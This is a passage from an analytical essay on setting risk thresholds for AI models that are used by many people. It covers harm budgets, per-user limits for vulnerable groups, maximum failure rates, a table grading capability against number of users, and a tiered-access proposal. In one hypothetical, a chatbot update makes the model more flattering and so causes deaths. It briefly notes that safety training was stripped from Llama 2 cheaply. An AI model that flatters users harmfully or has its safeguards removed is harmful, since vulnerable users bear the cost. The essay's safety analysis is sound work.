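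An AI company could similarly measure how often its chatbot gets doses wrong, and then estimate what share of those errors injure someone. That share is close to a guess. If 3% of wrong doses caused serious injury instead of 30%, the example's total would fall from 4 serious injuries per million users to 1.3. A company should therefore publish a range and say which inputs it measured. Even a rough estimate can distinguish 4 injuries a year from 4,000.

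There is also no agreed rate of harm for the budget. Warg and colleagues don't set one, but they expect it to depend partly on what society and customers will accept and partly on what the best current engineering can achieve. They concede that openly setting a permitted number of deaths may seem controversial, but argue that existing standards do the same thing less visibly.

Some industries have settled on acceptable levels of risk. British nuclear power, which Koessler and colleagues cite, has the same 1 in 10,000 limit for the public as HSE, and treats a yearly risk of death below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For self-driving cars, Koopman and Widen cite widely differing proposals. One was to deploy the cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers. Another study found that the public might tolerate cars four to five times as safe, but would broadly accept them only if they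 were a hundred times as safe. If human drivers caused 1,000 deaths, those standards would allow 900, 200 to 250, and 10 deaths respectively. The proposals differ this much even though the death rate for human drivers is well known, and nobody has a comparable figure for bad medical advice from relatives and websites.

A regulator could cap a model's yearly harm at the amount measured in the model's first year, which would avoid having to choose a number. If the model's use then doubled, its failure rate would have to halve. But this rewards a company that starts with a dangerous product, and a careful newcomer with few users would get a very low cap that it might exceed just by growing.

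British safety regulation has a principle that doesn't require a fixed numerical limit, and Feakins and colleagues recommend it for frontier AI. Risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, which means a company must keep reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle suits harms from mass use because a fix is easier to justify when more people benefit, as with the brake software. However, the company makes the case about its own costs, so somebody else has to check them.

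### Averages that hide the victims

Total harm can fall even as one group bears a disproportionate share of it. Koopman and Widen imagine self-driving cars that halve road deaths, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus, an outcome few people would accept. Warg and colleagues raise the same problem with their own budget of allowed deaths, since designers could use all of it on collisions with children if children proved harder to avoid. In a real but less extreme example, 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported occurred in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district.

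In the chatbot example, the chatbot's mistakes kill 50 of its 100 million users a year, half the permitted rate. Suppose all 50 are among the 0.15% of users (150,000 people) who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Their risk of being killed this way is then 1 in 3,000 a year, more than 300 times the limit per user. The average across all users is still within the limit because the other 99.85% face no risk.

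The simplest remedy is to apply the per-user limit separately to each vulnerable group. Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. For a chatbot, the groups might be children, people in crisis and people who talk to it for hours a day. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so the heaviest users may get worse answers than other users.

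The limit can't be applied to ever smaller groups. Among 1,000 people, a limit of one death per million per year allows 0.001 deaths, so a single death would exceed it a thousandfold even if the model was not unusually dangerous. The company also has to work out who belongs to each group, which for a mental health condition means inferring something very private.

Averages can also hide a bad design decision. Koopman and Widen describe a car whose automatic emergency braking saves lives but whose computer driver causes some deaths. Because the car is safer overall than older ones, the computer driver looks safe too. They call this a risk subsidy. The same could happen if a company updated a chatbot by adding a button that called a crisis line, which saved 30 lives a year, and by making the model more flattering, which caused 20 deaths a year. The update would save 10 lives a year on balance,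 but it would save 30 without the added flattery.

### Turning a tolerable risk into a threshold

Koessler and colleagues explain how a company could use a limit on risk, or risk threshold, to set its capability thresholds. The company, or preferably a regulator, first defines the risk threshold. For example, the threshold might be that the likelihood of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Analysts then map the ways a model could lead to that harm. They set the capability threshold at the abilities that would push the risk past the risk threshold, and identify the safeguards that would bring it back down.

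A company can account for exposure when it converts a risk threshold into a capability threshold. The earlier misuse calculation was based on an acceptable yearly chance of catastrophe of 1% and 1,000 expected attempts, so each attempt could have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If the company gave access only to vetted laboratories and expected 10 attempts, it could allow a 1 in 1,000 chance. The same risk threshold would therefore give a strict capability threshold for public release and a looser one for limited release. The looser threshold would be safe only while the company kept control of the weights.

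For wrong answers, the method has to produce a different kind of requirement. Capability thresholds catch models that are too good at something dangerous, whereas a model that gets doses wrong is usually not good enough. The limit on risk should therefore become a maximum failure rate:

maximum failure rate = permitted injuries / (risky questions × share of errors that injure)

If a model is asked a billion risky questions a year, 30% of its errors cause injury, and 1,000 injuries a year are permitted, it may get at most one question in 300,000 wrong. If it is asked only 10 million, the limit is one in 3,000. Engineers use the same division to find a safety integrity level (SIL), except that here the demand rate is for all users together.

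Koessler and colleagues list several arguments for risk thresholds. Thresholds would help align companies' conduct with what society cares about, direct safety spending more consistently, make it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing the results, and avoid fixing particular safeguards too early. The arguments against them include the unreliability of risk estimates and the difficulty of weighing harms against benefits for a general-purpose technology. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define such thresholds.

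Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, the permitted chance of success would be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. They advise leaving a margin of safety, which favours the stricter figure. But margins multiply, so an analyst who makes each of four inputs ten times too pessimistic ends up with a threshold 10,000 times too strict, which a company would have good reason to ignore. It is better to use realistic inputs and add one visible margin at the end.

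### A table of capability and reach

A regulator that distrusted such calculations could instead use a table with capability on one axis and the number of users on the other. The boundaries and grades here are illustrative.

| | Under 1 million users | 1 million to 100 million | Over 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well below every capability threshold | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Close to a threshold | 2 | 3 | 4 |
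| Above a threshold | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Grade 1 would require ordinary testing and a way for users to report harm. Grade 2 would add regular measurement of exposure and failure rates. Grade 3 would add staged releases and an outside audit, and grade 4 would add the strict safeguards that companies now reserve for models above a threshold.

Every cell in the bottom row has the same grade because a small user base must not lower the grade of a model with a dangerous ability. Adding the two scores, as engineers in effect do for an ASIL, would wrongly give a model that could help build a weapon but had few users the same total as a harmless model with many. The middle row covers the case of a model that is just below a capability threshold but gets twice as many attempts from attackers as a model just above it.

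The developer would supply the number of users, and whoever tests the model would choose the row. The model would need a new grade whenever it moved into another column, and work on that grade would have to start before the move. If use grew sixfold a year, as ChatGPT's message traffic did, a model with 20 million users would reach 100 million in about eleven months. If the audit began only then, use might double before it was finished.

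Counting users would also put some products in the wrong column. Suppose a translation tool has 200 million users, and one in 100 of them has one risky conversation a year, for a total of 2 million. A companion app with 900,000 users who each have 20 would produce 18 million, yet its user count puts it in the left-hand column. Columns based on the number of risky situations per year would put the two products in the right order. The company would first have to measure that number, and could use user counts until it had done so.

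Popular products would also face stricter requirements under this scheme, but they could spread the cost over many users. A $5 million audit would cost 5 cents per user for a product with 100 million users. For an app with 100,000 users it would cost $50 per user, which is a good reason not to require one from every small developer.

### Limiting access instead of counting it

The designs described so far take the number of users as given and adjust the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, by Toh and Jain, instead proposes restricting access to a model according to its capabilities. Models for learning can be open to everyone, without registration. Users of models for research and development must provide more identification as the models become more capable. The most capable are available only to vetted organisations, and their use is recorded.

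Four things determine a model's tier: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious mistakes would be in the field where people use it, and its purpose together with its safety record. The model goes in the highest tier that any of the four indicates, so a company can't put a powerful model in the open tier by calling it educational. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to assign the tiers.

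This is a sensible way to limit exposure to catastrophic misuse, where the main concern is a few malicious people getting access. It also accounts for how little protection safeguards give once anyone can download a model. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200. Toh and Jain also acknowledge that restricting the best models concentrates power in fewer hands, and that weights will sometimes leak.

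Like the companies' tiers, the scheme leaves out the number of users, which matters for harms from mass use. Breadth of access describes only the conditions for getting a model, and a service that checks every customer's identity could still have a billion customers. Toh and Jain do count mass communication at scale as a field with serious consequences, but an ordinary chatbot that gives medical advice might not qualify.

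This matters most in the open tier. Toh and Jain treat that tier as low-stakes, with minimal accountability and no need to trace users, and consider the power to correct a model after release largely unnecessary there. A small free model could become a country's most popular source of health advice under those terms. If it gave the wrong dose for a common medicine, nobody would know how many people had asked, and the developer couldn't correct the copies already on their phones.
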